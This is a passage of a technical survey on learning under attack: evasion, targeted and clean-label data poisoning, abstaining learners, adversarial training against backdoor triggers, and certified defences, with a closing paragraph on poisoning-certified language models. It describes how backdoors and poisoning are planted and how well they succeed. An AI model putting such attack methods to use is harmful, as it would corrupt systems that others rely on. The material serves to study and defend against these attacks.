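More generally, Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem rules out an exponential lower bound relative to the benchmark R\*(r₂) for linear classifiers or conjunctions under evasion alone.

For linear classifiers, a short argument also covers deletion followed by evasion. Suppose the learner runs RERM at radius r₂ on the examples that remain. Its classifier makes no more robust errors on them than the best linear classifier does. Even if it also fails on every deleted example, its robust loss on the original sample exceeds that of the best classifier by at most η. Robust errors converge uniformly for linear classifiers, so with enough data its robust loss on new inputs is at most slightly above

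R\*(r₂) + η.

The argument holds even if the poisoner sees the whole sample, because it only requires the original examples to be independent. Under this notion of risk, the same two attacks that make linear classifiers unlearnable under error-region risk raise the learner's risk to at most η above the benchmark. The argument doesn't extend to classes where RERM fails even on clean data and the learner has to take a vote.

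The benchmark R\*(r₂) can itself be high, so Diochnos and colleagues also asked when a learner can make the total corrupted-input risk small, not just close to the benchmark. That requires a margin between the classes, which is hard to get in a concentrated space. If each class has probability 1/2, almost every input in such a space lies close to both classes. With a wide enough margin, the two notions of risk coincide for small perturbations, and the bound for linear classifiers then limits the damage from both attacks to about η.

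Whether the impossibility theorem applies to real data therefore depends on whether real data are concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by reducing images to a series of lower resolutions, which changed the input dimension n but not the content. As the resolution increased, each class occupied an exponentially shrinking share of the space of possible images. Most concentration theorems instead assume that each class is spread smoothly over the space. Earlier work had shown that robust classifiers can exist only if some class is localised in this exponentially small share, so the result also removes one obstacle to them.

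Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consistently found that higher resolutions made neural networks easier to fool, including networks trained for robustness. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

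## What if the adversary corrupts the training data with the test input in mind?

An adversary who knows the test input can force an error of order dη by replacing a fraction η of the training data, without changing the test input. The adversary's knowledge of the test input is the only link between the training and test stages here. In a hybrid attack, the poisoner has to act before it knows the test input. A learner that may abstain can avoid many of these errors by refusing to answer, though in high dimensions it may have to refuse on most inputs.

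### A fresh budget for every test input

This attack is called instance-targeted poisoning. The adversary sees the training sample and the test example (x, y), replaces up to ηm of the m training examples, and succeeds if the learner then mislabels x. For example, a loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's training data cares only about the decision on their own application.

Under nasty noise, the adversary also sees the whole sample, but it has to choose one corrupted data set S′ for all test inputs. A targeted adversary can choose a different S′ for each. If ĥ_S′ is the classifier that the learner builds from S′, the two errors are

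max over S′ of Pr_x[ĥ_S′(x) ≠ y],

Pr_x[some S′ gives ĥ_S′(x) ≠ y].

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that in the realizable setting the lowest achievable second error is of order dη. Their lower bound uses d points that the class can label in every possible way. One point is common, and each of the other d − 1 has probability η/2.

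With d = 50 and η = 0.1%, there are 49 rare points with a probability of 0.05% each, or 2.45% in total. In a sample of 100,000, each rare point appears about 50 times, and the adversary may change 100 examples. If the test input is a rare point, the adversary can therefore give all its copies any label. The other points don't help the learner, because the class allows every combination of labels. A learner that trusts the labels it sees for the test input is wrong on every rare point, for an error of 2.45%. No strategy does better than ignoring those labels and guessing, which gives an error of about 1.2%.

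An untargeted adversary with the same 100 changes could relabel all the copies of only two rare points. The targeted adversary can attack any of the 49, because it uses all its changes on the one that appears as the test input. The factor d comes from this difference. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of changes the adversary can make grows in proportion to the number of copies.

The learner that achieves error of order dη splits the sample into about 7ηm blocks, trains a classifier on each with the one-inclusion graph algorithm, and takes a majority vote. The adversary can corrupt only about one block in seven, so the vote is wrong only if many classifiers from uncorrupted blocks are also wrong. Each block has about 1/(7η) examples, or 143 when η = 0.1%, however large the sample is. Larger blocks would mean fewer classifiers, and the adversary could corrupt a larger share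 of them.

The explicit upper bound is 42dη, which is above 100% in the example and falls below 10% only when η is less than about 0.005%. The lower bound is dη/32, or 0.16%. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales but leaves its size uncertain by a large factor. The vote is also improper. For linear classifiers, Hanneke and colleagues give a proper learner with an error of order d³η, and they leave open whether a proper learner can do better.

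### When no classifier is perfect

*Agnostic Learning Under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) showed that in the agnostic setting, the optimal excess error over the best classifier in the class is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 50 and η = 0.1%, √(dη) is about 22%, ignoring constants, while dη is 5%.

The square root appears even in the simplest case, predicting a coin toss from m earlier tosses of the same coin. Suppose η = 0.01% and the learner's excess error on clean data is below 0.5%. The learner must predict heads at least three-quarters of the time for a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, and at most a quarter of the time for one that lands heads 49% of the time. So its probability of predicting heads rises by at least 50 percentage points as the coin's chance of heads goes from 49% to 51%. If we divide that range into 100 steps of 0.02 points each, the probability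 of predicting heads must rise by at least half a point on one of them.

The adversary chooses a coin in the middle of that step. If the test toss is heads, the adversary changes 0.01% of the training tosses from heads to tails, and if the test toss is tails, it does the reverse. This adds about 0.25 percentage points to the learner's error, 25 times the corruption rate.

With d coins, each has about m/d tosses in the sample, and the adversary can aim all its corruptions at the coin the learner has to predict. The corruption rate for that coin is then dη, so the excess error is of order √(dη). The adversary must choose the coins' biases independently at random, or the learner could infer one coin's bias from the tosses of the others. The paper also shows that for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which the excess error is at least of this order for infinitely many sample sizes.

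To match this bound, the learner has to randomise. Consider a deterministic learner that sees a million tosses of a fair coin and predicts the side that came up more often. In 99% of samples, the number of heads is within 1,300 of half a million, so the adversary can make the wrong side the majority by changing 0.13% of the tosses. The learner then errs about 99% of the time, whereas random guessing would err only half the time. Every deterministic learner has this weakness for some coin. In the realizable setting, however, a deterministic learner is optimal up to constants.

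The randomised learner chooses each classifier with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of training errors it makes. Changing a few examples changes these probabilities only slightly. Differential privacy uses the same technique to limit how much any one person's data influences the output.

The learner doesn't have to keep its random choices secret. It can draw a number u between 0 and 1 and predict heads whenever its probability of heads exceeds u. If the test toss is tails, the adversary wants to make that probability as high as possible, whatever u is, so knowing u doesn't help the adversary choose a better data set. Knowing u would help if the adversary could then choose the coin, but the coin is fixed before the adversary sees u.

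### Attacks that add only correct examples

A targeted adversary can cause errors using only correctly labelled examples. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) allows it to add as many of these to the training data as it likes. The attackable rate is the share of test inputs on which it can cause an error this way. A monotone adversary also adds correctly labelled examples, but without knowing the test input. The error under its attack can still go to zero as m grows, while the attackable rate may stay high.

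Suppose every point between 0 and 1 is negative, and the learner labels as positive the longest interval that contains no negative example. With a large clean sample, this interval is short and the error is small. But the adversary can add negative examples everywhere except in the gap around the test input, until that gap is the longest. Every test input outside the sample is therefore attackable. If the learner instead returns the shortest interval containing all the positive examples, its attackable rate equals its ordinary error.

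For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, no learner can drive the attackable rate to zero. The proof is easiest to picture in three dimensions. All inputs lie on a sphere, and the true boundary is a plane that cuts the sphere in a circle. The data are all positive and spread evenly over this circle. To attack a test input x, the adversary draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at x, and adds m points from it. These points lie on the negative side of the true boundary, so their negative labels are correct.

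The learner now sees a positive circle and a negative circle that touch at x. Either circle is equally likely to be the original, with the adversary having added the other. The true label of x is the label of the original circle, so the learner is wrong half the time, whatever m is. A class of finite VC dimension can therefore be learnable in the ordinary sense but not under clean-label attack.

Many other classes do withstand the attack, including every class of VC dimension 1, unions of a fixed number of intervals, and all intersection-closed classes. For intersection-closed classes, Blum and colleagues show that (21d + 16·ln(3/δ))/ε examples are enough. For rectangles in the plane, with d = 4, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is about 15,000. The learner again outputs the smallest rectangle around the positive examples, and adding correctly labeled examples can't make that rectangle less accurate.

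A margin makes linear classifiers learnable again, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the input dimension n. With n = 2,561 and a gap of 1/8 between the classes, in a space of radius about 1, any learner needs more than 250 million examples on some problems to bring the attackable rate down to 1%. The maximum-margin rule can need more than 60 million even if the adversary can add only one example.

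If the adversary can add at most t examples, about dt/ε examples are enough to learn any class, up to logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many. Setting t = ηm again gives an error of order dη. The learner is also a vote over blocks, and it works just as well if the added labels are wrong. Requiring an adversary with a limited budget to use correct labels therefore doesn't make the worst case fundamentally easier.

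### What a learner gains by abstaining

A user can see from the vote over blocks how stable a prediction is. If 80 of 100 blocks vote positive and 20 negative, the adversary has to corrupt at least 30 blocks to change the result, so changing 29 examples can't affect it. But stability doesn't guarantee correctness, since a classifier that always answers "negative" is perfectly stable and still wrong on every positive input.

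In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) offer a guarantee of correctness instead. For each test input, their learner outputs a label and a corruption level. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true classifier belongs to the class and the adversary has corrupted at most that fraction of the training data, even if every change was aimed at this input. If the learner can't give any guarantee, it abstains.

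To find the level, the learner fits the class to the data twice, once requiring the classifier to label x positive and once requiring it to label x negative. Suppose the best classifier that labels x positive disagrees with 0.4% of the training labels, and the best one that labels x negative disagrees with 6%. If x were negative, the adversary would have had to corrupt at least 6% of the data. The answer "positive" is therefore guaranteed to be correct at any corruption level below 6%.

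A guarantee at level η holds for an input x under every possible attack exactly when x gets the same label from every classifier that differs from the true one on at most a fraction 2η of the clean sample. If one of these classifiers labels x differently from the true one, the adversary can relabel half of the examples on which the two differ. Both classifiers then fit the data equally well, so no learner can be sure which is right.

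In the example with 49 rare points, the learner gives a guaranteed answer at the common point, which makes up 97.55% of inputs, and abstains at the rare ones. If it never abstained, its error would be at least 1.2%. However, it has to abstain at the rare points even when nobody has attacked, because fifty consistent labels in 100,000 examples guarantee an answer only against corruption below 0.05%, and the user asked for protection against 0.1%.

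Suppose the classifiers are linear and pass through the origin, the inputs are spread evenly over a ball, and the sample is large. With η = 1%, the classifiers within 2η of the true one are those with a boundary tilted from it by at most 3.6 degrees, so the learner has to abstain on inputs within 3.6 degrees of the true boundary. Balcan and colleagues use a general bound to show that more than 80% of inputs get a guaranteed answer when n = 9, and the exact figure is about 86%. The table gives the share of inputs without a guarantee, calculated from their characterisation.

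| Input dimension n | η = 0.1% | η = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 9 | 1.4% | 14% |
| 100 | 5% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 95% |

In high dimensions, most points on a ball lie at a small angle to any given plane through its centre, so tilting the plane even slightly affects many of them. No learner that guarantees correctness can do better than these figures, even with unlimited data. Balcan and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that handles targeted malicious noise for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian. The region where it gives guarantees is close to the largest possible.

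Unlimited clean-label attacks are harder to handle this way. A learner is never wrong under such an attack if it answers only when all classifiers that fit the data agree. But on the circle, it would abstain on every input outside the sample, because a slightly tilted plane can separate any single point from the rest. Blum and colleagues had left open how many examples a learner needs if it may abstain on only a small share of inputs.

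### Guarantees when the test input has moved

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to test-time attacks, but with clean training data. The learner outputs a label and a radius. Under corrupted-input risk, the label is correct for the original input as long as the adversary moved that input by less than the radius. The learner uses the largest radius at which all classifiers that fit the data assign the same label to every point in the ball around the input it sees.

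The adversary can try to weaken this guarantee by moving the input towards the boundary. Balcan and colleagues therefore measure the share of original inputs that keep a radius of at least b after the adversary has moved them by up to a. For linear classifiers, Euclidean perturbations and a family of distributions that includes the standard Gaussian, this share is at least 1 − 2(a + b), minus a term that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. With a = b = 0.05, the bound approaches 80%, while the true share for Gaussian inputs approaches 92% because only 8% of them lie within 0.1 of the boundary.

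Under error-region risk, a label that is certain at the perturbed input is correct no matter how far the adversary moved the input. The adversary can do harm only by moving the input to a point where the learner abstains. In the earlier 1,000-bit example, a learner that abstains whenever the short and long rules disagree is never wrong, but the adversary can make it abstain on any input with ten flips.

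A learner can also combine the guarantees against poisoning and perturbation, although neither paper states this. The learner considers every classifier that disagrees with at most a fraction η of the training labels, and answers only if all of them give the same label to every point within distance r of the input it receives. If the adversary replaced at most a fraction η of the training data and moved the input by less than r, the true classifier is one of those considered and the original input is one of those points. The answer is therefore correct, even if the adversary corrupted the training data with this input in mind.

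For Gaussian inputs with n = 9, η = 1% and a test radius of 0.05, this learner can guarantee an answer on about 79% of inputs under both attacks if the sample is large. That share is 86% under poisoning alone and 92% under the test-time attack alone. The shares without a guarantee under each attack alone, 14% and 8%, add up to roughly the 21% under both.

### Very flexible classes

Such guarantees become useless if the class is too flexible. The learner has to abstain on x if two classifiers in the class fit the training data perfectly but disagree on x, and a class that allows any labelling has such a pair for every input outside the training data. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2025) therefore adds an assumption about how complex the true classifier can be. Blum and Saless want guarantees that cover malicious or unusual data both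 in training and at test time.

The user chooses b, the number of poisoned examples the learner should tolerate. The learner outputs a label for the test input x and two complexity levels. The first is the complexity of the simplest classifier that makes at most b training errors and gives x this label. The second is the complexity of the simplest classifier that makes at most b training errors and gives x the other label. If the adversary added at most b examples and the true classifier is less complex than the second level, the label is correct. If the second level doesn't exceed the first, the learner abstains.

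Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with 100 negative examples on the left and 100 positive ones on the right, and b = 3. Complexity here is the number of times the label changes along the line. For an input in the middle of the positive examples, the simplest classifier has one change. Labeling that input negative with at most three errors requires a negative interval among the positives, which means three changes. The learner therefore answers "positive" with levels of 1 and 3, which is correct if the true labels change fewer than three times. For an input just beyond the second positive example, moving the single change past it causes only two errors. Both levels are then 1, so the learner abstains.

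Blum and Saless also let complexity depend on the test input x, for example by treating a classifier as more complex the closer its boundary comes to x. If b = 3 and the classifier is otherwise unrestricted, it can label x negative only by labeling a ball around x negative, and that ball can contain at most three positive training examples. If the fourth-nearest positive example is 0.2 away and the fourth-nearest negative one is 2 away, the learner answers "positive". That answer is guaranteed to be correct if the true boundary is more than 0.2 from x.

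Under that condition, all points within 0.2 of x have the same true label, so the answer is correct even if an adversary moved the test input by up to 0.2. For an input far from all the training data, the guarantee holds only if the boundary is implausibly far away, so the user can treat the prediction as unreliable.

These guarantees can take a lot of computation, because the general method solves a new optimisation problem for each test input. For some complexity measures, including the number of changes on a line, Blum and Saless avoid this by reusing work done during training.

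### When the adversary chooses every example

In online learning, the learner predicts one label per round, finds out whether it was right, and tries to make few mistakes in total. There is no data distribution or separate training stage. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) adds test-time perturbations to this game. In each round, the adversary shows the learner a perturbed input z, and the learner predicts a label. The adversary then reveals the correct label and a clean input x that could have been perturbed into z, and it can choose both after seeing the prediction. In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class must correctly label every allowed perturbation of every clean input.

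Without perturbations, the number of mistakes depends on the Littlestone dimension. This is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of inputs in which, for every path from the root to a leaf, some classifier in the class gives the labels along that path. The adversary can present the inputs along a path in this tree and declare each prediction wrong. Gourdeau gives the example of classifiers that are each positive at a single real number. There are infinitely many of them, but the dimension is 1 because one positive example identifies the classifier.

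For the robust game, Ashkezari defines the U-adversarial Littlestone dimension, where U stands for the perturbation sets. Each node of the tree holds two clean inputs, one for each label, whose perturbation sets overlap. The adversary shows the learner a point in the overlap and then reveals whichever clean input makes the prediction wrong. For every path, some classifier must correctly label all perturbations of the inputs revealed along it. The dimension is the maximum depth of such a tree, and it equals the optimal number of mistakes in the realizable setting.

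To achieve this number, the learner keeps all classifiers that are robustly correct on the examples so far. If z could have come from only two clean inputs, one for each label, the learner predicts the label that would leave the set of classifiers with the larger dimension. Each mistake then reduces the dimension by at least one. If z could have come from more clean inputs, the learner looks for one that would leave a set with a larger dimension than any clean input with the other label would.

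The robust dimension is never larger than the ordinary one. A robust classifier is also correct on the perturbed inputs the learner sees, so an ordinary online learner could train on those. In the realizable setting, perturbations therefore don't increase the optimal number of mistakes, and they can reduce it. In the earlier example where the adversary may replace any input with any other, the learner makes at most one mistake.

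For thresholds on a line, perturbations make no difference. The adversary tests whether the threshold lies above or below a point c by showing c and then revealing either a negative input at c − r₂ or a positive one at c + r₂. With 1,024 possible thresholds, it can halve the remaining options ten times, forcing a mistake each time. With a continuous range of thresholds, it can force mistakes forever, even though a modest sample is enough to learn thresholds when the examples come from a fixed distribution.

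In the agnostic setting, we compare the learner with the best classifier in the class, counting that classifier as wrong in a round if any allowed perturbation of the clean input fools it. Let L be the robust dimension and T the number of rounds. Ashkezari shows that the expected number of extra mistakes is at most of order √(L·T·log T), and that no learner can guarantee fewer than order √(L·T). With L = 10 and T = 10,000, these bounds are about 960 and 316, ignoring constants.

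The learner can work from a list of N candidate descriptions of the perturbation sets, as long as one of them is right. It can run one learner for each candidate and predict what the majority predicts, dropping learners that make mistakes and starting again when none are left. In the realizable setting, it makes at most (L + 1)·log₂ N mistakes, where L is the dimension for the true perturbation sets. With L = 10 and eight candidates, the bound is 33 mistakes.

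## Do neural networks behave as the theory predicts?

When both perturbations are small, neural networks largely behave as the theory predicts. Adversarial training protects a network against small changes to its training images. If the adversary can also perturb the test images, training at the test radius is not enough, but training at a larger radius restores the lost robustness. Experiments on backdoors have given conflicting results, partly because the planted patterns often lie outside the set of perturbations the network was trained to resist. Existing certificates that cover both training and test attacks hold only for far less corruption than the experiments used.

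Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. Random guessing is right 10% of the time. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, and a radius of 8/255 lets the adversary change every value by up to 8, which people hardly notice.

### Small changes to the training images

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) perturbed the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 8/255, left the labels correct, and measured accuracy on clean test images. Standard training reached 94.6% with clean training data, but between 9.4% and 61.4% with data perturbed in six ways. Adversarial training reached 85.2% with clean training data and between 82.8% and 86.7% with the perturbed data. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, so the protection comes from training on damaging perturbations in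 particular.

One of the six attacks added the same faint random pattern to every image in a class. The standard network's accuracy fell to 10.1%, apparently because it learned to recognise the patterns instead of the objects in the photographs. Adversarial training made the patterns unreliable as clues and kept accuracy at 84.6%.

Tao and colleagues prove that a classifier's ordinary error on clean data is at most its robust loss on the perturbed data at the training radius r₁. This is the r₁ + r₂ rule with clean test inputs (r₂ = 0), and the radius it gives can be larger than the best one. In a test with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, the best radius for adversarial training was about 0.4 against two of the attacks and about 0.25 against two others.

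Researchers have since designed training perturbations that are meant to remain effective under adversarial training. They often call the perturbed data "unlearnable examples", because a data set's owner can use them to stop others from training on it. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports the following accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

| Radius of adversarial training | Clean training data | Perturbed training data |
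|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.3% | 78.2% |
| 4/255 | 86.4% | 83.4% |
| 8/255 | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.2% | 58.2% |

A wider radius removes most of the damage but lowers accuracy even on clean data, so the best radius against this attack is 4/255. The perturbations in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reduced accuracy further than earlier ones at most radii, yet two defences designed for such data still recovered more than 80%. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports an accuracy of 74.5% after adversarial training, 21.5% below training on the original images. The comparison appears to be with standard training. If so, part of the gap is the accuracy that adversarial training usually loses, which was about nine percentage points in the 2021 experiment.

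### Robust accuracy when both stages are attacked

High accuracy on clean test images doesn't show that a network is still robust, so Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) also attacked the test images in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* They set the radii of the training and test perturbations to 8/255 and used the same radius for adversarial training, the usual choice. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several test-time attacks. The table shows accuracy with clean training data, then with perturbed training data.

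| Data set | Accuracy on clean test images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% → 88.1% | 47.0% → 35.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.0% → 96.1% | 50.5% → 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 56.2% → 62.2% | 24.3% → 18.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.3% → 55.9% | 18.5% → 12.5% |

Robust accuracy fell on all four data sets while ordinary accuracy rose. Someone who tested only on clean images would conclude that the perturbed data had improved the network. Four earlier kinds of training perturbation, designed to reduce ordinary accuracy, changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than three points.

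The harmful perturbation made the training images easier to classify. Tao and colleagues explain its effect with a mixture of two Gaussians, labelled +1 and −1. One strong coordinate of the input averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, while many weak coordinates average μ and −μ, where μ is much smaller than 1. An ordinary learner uses the weak coordinates because together they are very informative, but a test-time adversary can easily reverse them.

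If the adversary pushes every coordinate of each training input by r₁ towards the side of that input's label, the averages in the positive class become 1 + r₁ for the strong coordinate and μ + r₁ for the weak ones. Adversarial training at radius r₁ pushes the inputs back by the same amount, which returns the averages to their clean values, 1 and μ. The best linear classifier for these averages is the ordinary one, which relies on the weak coordinates. With μ = 0.01, 30,000 weak coordinates, noise of standard deviation 1/3 and both radii equal to 0.02, this classifier's robust accuracy is below 1%, while that of a classifier using only the strong coordinate would be above 99%.

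The learner drops the weak coordinates only if the radius of adversarial training is at least r₁ + μ, which is 0.03 in the example. The r₁ + r₂ rule gives a radius of 0.04. If the adversary instead pushes the training inputs away from their own label, training at the test radius still gives the robust classifier. So whether training at the test radius fails badly depends on the attack.

Tao and colleagues also state that training at radius 2r is sufficient for any data distribution when r₁ = r₂ = r. This is the r₁ + r₂ rule for equal radii. Their proof applies the first step of the argument for that rule to the training set, showing that a small robust loss at 2r on the perturbed examples implies a small robust loss at r on the clean ones. But it doesn't show that training at 2r can achieve a small loss on the perturbed examples, and it doesn't cover new inputs.

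"Sufficient" is therefore too strong if it means that the learner achieves good robust accuracy. As in the earlier example on the line, RERM at radius 2r may return a constant classifier even though a perfectly robust one exists. The guarantee of Awasthi and colleagues compares the learner with the best classifier at radius 3r, so it implies good robust accuracy only if the data have enough margin for that larger radius.

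On CIFAR-10, the best radius was 14/255, below the 16/255 that the rule gives. Training at that radius raised robust accuracy on the perturbed data from 35.4% to 48.6%, above the 47.0% from clean data at the usual radius. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 88.1% to 80.0%. Two other versions of adversarial training did best at 12/255 and 14/255. The rule has to cover every perturbation within the radius, including ones worse than those in the experiment. A larger radius also makes it harder for the network to fit the data.

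Perturbed training images can still improve robustness. When a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images were clean and the rest perturbed, robust accuracy under a somewhat weaker test-time attack was 43.7%, compared with 38.0% for training on the clean fifth alone and 50.6% for a fully clean training set.

### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the adversary adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network links it to a target class. At test time, the adversary adds the trigger to an input to make the network predict that class. The network behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. This hybrid attack uses the same trigger for poisoning and evasion.

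Weng, Lee and Wu found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that adversarial training made backdoors more effective. They added small trigger patches to correctly labelled images at a poisoning rate of 5%. The patches were 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and 21 × 21 on ImageNet (larger photographs). The table shows the results for standard training, followed by those for adversarial training at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

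| Data set | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% → 98.8% | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% → 79.3% | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% → 55.5% | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

With a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, backdoor success rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. A training method that gives certified robustness at test time had the same side effect on MNIST, raising backdoor success from 36.3% to 92.4%.

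Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features the network learns. Adversarial training discourages the network from using faint features that a small perturbation can reverse, so it relies more on clear, stable ones, such as a patch that always appears with the same label. In the meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), the NeurIPS reviewers preferred the narrower claim that robust networks pick up class-consistent triggers more readily, rather than the claim that there is a general trade-off between adversarial and backdoor robustness.

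The bound for small perturbations doesn't rule this out. A patch changes a few pixels by much more than 8/255, so the poisoned images lie outside the radius within which adversarial training protects. The theory doesn't guarantee protection outside that radius, but it also doesn't predict that protection against evasion must weaken protection against backdoors.

The trade-off did depend on the radius and the kind of perturbation. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, planted a 3 × 3 patch in CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. With adversarial training at a radius of 12/255, the backdoor still worked every time. At 16/255, it almost never worked, but accuracy on clean images had dropped to about 70%.

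Training against small displacements of pixels worked much better than training against changes in colour, presumably because displacing pixels distorts the trigger patch. The backdoor succeeded 3% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 84%. This training worked poorly against a trigger that blends a faint picture into the whole image, but ordinary adversarial training at a radius of only 4/255 reduced that trigger's success from 98.5% to 4.6%. Training against both kinds of perturbation reduced average success across seven backdoors from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. The learner has to train against a kind of perturbation that disrupts the trigger, though it doesn't need to know which trigger the adversary used.

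Later results are still mixed. In *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), adversarial training reduced backdoor success from 100% to between 0% and 5% at four levels of corruption, and the networks remained robust at test time, with a robust loss between 9% and 19%. The robust loss on the training set rose from 9% without corruption to 41% at the highest level, so an unusually high robust training loss may be a sign of corrupted data. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that, for another kind of trigger on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy but left the backdoor intact.

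*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) shows theoretically, using a simplified model of network training, that adversarial training can weaken poisoning by making predictions less sensitive to the planted pattern. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarizes the experimental literature more cautiously than Weng and colleagues did, saying that networks that resist certain evasion attacks "may become more vulnerable to backdoor attacks".

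### Attacks planned together

*A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) examines whether the two attacks strengthen each other. Its adversary alters the network itself during training and later perturbs a chosen test input, planning both changes together. The experiments used CIFAR-10, part of ImageNet, traffic signs and images of skin lesions.

Each change is measured on a scale where 1 is the amount the adversary needs when using that attack alone. On the skin images, perturbing the input by 0.2 gave the adversary's chosen label about 25% confidence, altering the network by 0.2 gave it about 40%, and doing both gave it more than 80%. On traffic signs, allowing an input perturbation of only 0.05 cut the altered network's errors on other inputs by almost half, which makes the tampering harder to notice.

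Adversarial training after the tampering did not stop the joint attack. On the skin images, the joint attack then succeeded almost 80% of the time, while an ordinary evasion attack succeeded less than 40% of the time with a perturbation at least about 30 times as large. This agrees with the theory that attacks which do little alone can be harmful together. But an adversary who edits the network directly has more power than one who can only change a fraction η of the data, so these numbers don't measure how much harm poisoning of a given size can do.

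### Certificates that cover both stages

Experiments test only particular attacks, whereas a certificate proves that a prediction stays the same under every attack within stated limits. Certificates for test-time attacks are usually computed for a network that has already been trained, so an adversary can weaken them by corrupting the training data. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) showed this for networks that average their predictions over random noise.

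Voting is the simplest way to cover both stages. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) splits the training data into separate parts, trains a network on each, and applies an existing test-time certificate to every network. Suppose that 80 of 100 networks label an input "cat" and are certified to keep that label under any perturbation within r₂. Another 12 are certified for "dog", and 8 have no certificate. In the worst case, those 8 all vote "dog", which makes the count 80 to 20. As in the earlier vote over blocks, 29 poisoned examples can't overturn that majority, so the prediction "cat" is guaranteed to hold against 29 poisoned training examples and a test perturbation of up to r₂ at the same time.

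Other methods train each network on a small random subsample, as in bagging. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports a certified accuracy of 96.95% with 50 poisoned training examples and clean test inputs. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the vote is correct and provably stable. In *BagFlip*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni also randomly change the features of the training and test inputs, which extends the guarantee to triggers.

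To compare these limits with the backdoor experiments, suppose each network trains on 100 images drawn at random from 50,000. If 50 of the 50,000 are poisoned, about 9.5% of the networks train on at least one poisoned image. A winning class with more than 59.5% of the votes then can't lose, because it keeps a majority even if all the affected networks switch. With 250 poisoned images, the number in Gao and colleagues' patch experiment, the winner needs more than 89.4%. With 2,500, as in their test of the blended trigger, 99.4% of the networks are affected, and this argument gives no guarantee. Smaller subsamples would reduce the share of affected networks, but networks trained on so few images are inaccurate.

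Votes over subsets also can't handle an adversary who changes every training image slightly, because every subset is then corrupted. For that, one can add random noise to the training data. *RAB* (2020) describes a method that trains many networks, each on a differently noised copy of the training set, and also smooths the predictions on the test input. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the standard bound for such smoothing guarantees the prediction whenever

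√(sum of the squared lengths of all changes to the training inputs and the test input) < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here p is a lower bound on the probability that a network trained and tested with fresh noise gives the winning label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

If 1,000 such networks all agree, then p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the total change may be up to 2.46σ. At σ = 1, the limit is 2.46, but the networks would rarely agree, because σ is then as large as the whole range of a pixel value, from 0 to 1. Changing every colour value of one CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a change of length 1.74, so the certificate covers a change of this size to both the test image and one training image. Tao and colleagues allowed it in all 50,000 training images, for a total length of up to 389, about 160 times the limit. Spread evenly over the training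 set, the certified change would be about 0.05/255 per colour value.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes training-time certification as far less developed than test-time certification. It encodes the adversary's options, every training step and the test objective in one optimisation problem. Solving that problem determines exactly whether an attack within the adversary's limits can succeed. The result applies to one training procedure with a fixed starting point and order of examples.

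Certified defences also exist for language models. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* replaces noise on pixels with random edits to vulnerable parts of a text, and also smooths the model's parameters. The limit on the attack is an edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring characters. The method doesn't need access to the poisoned training data, so a user can apply it to a model that someone else trained.
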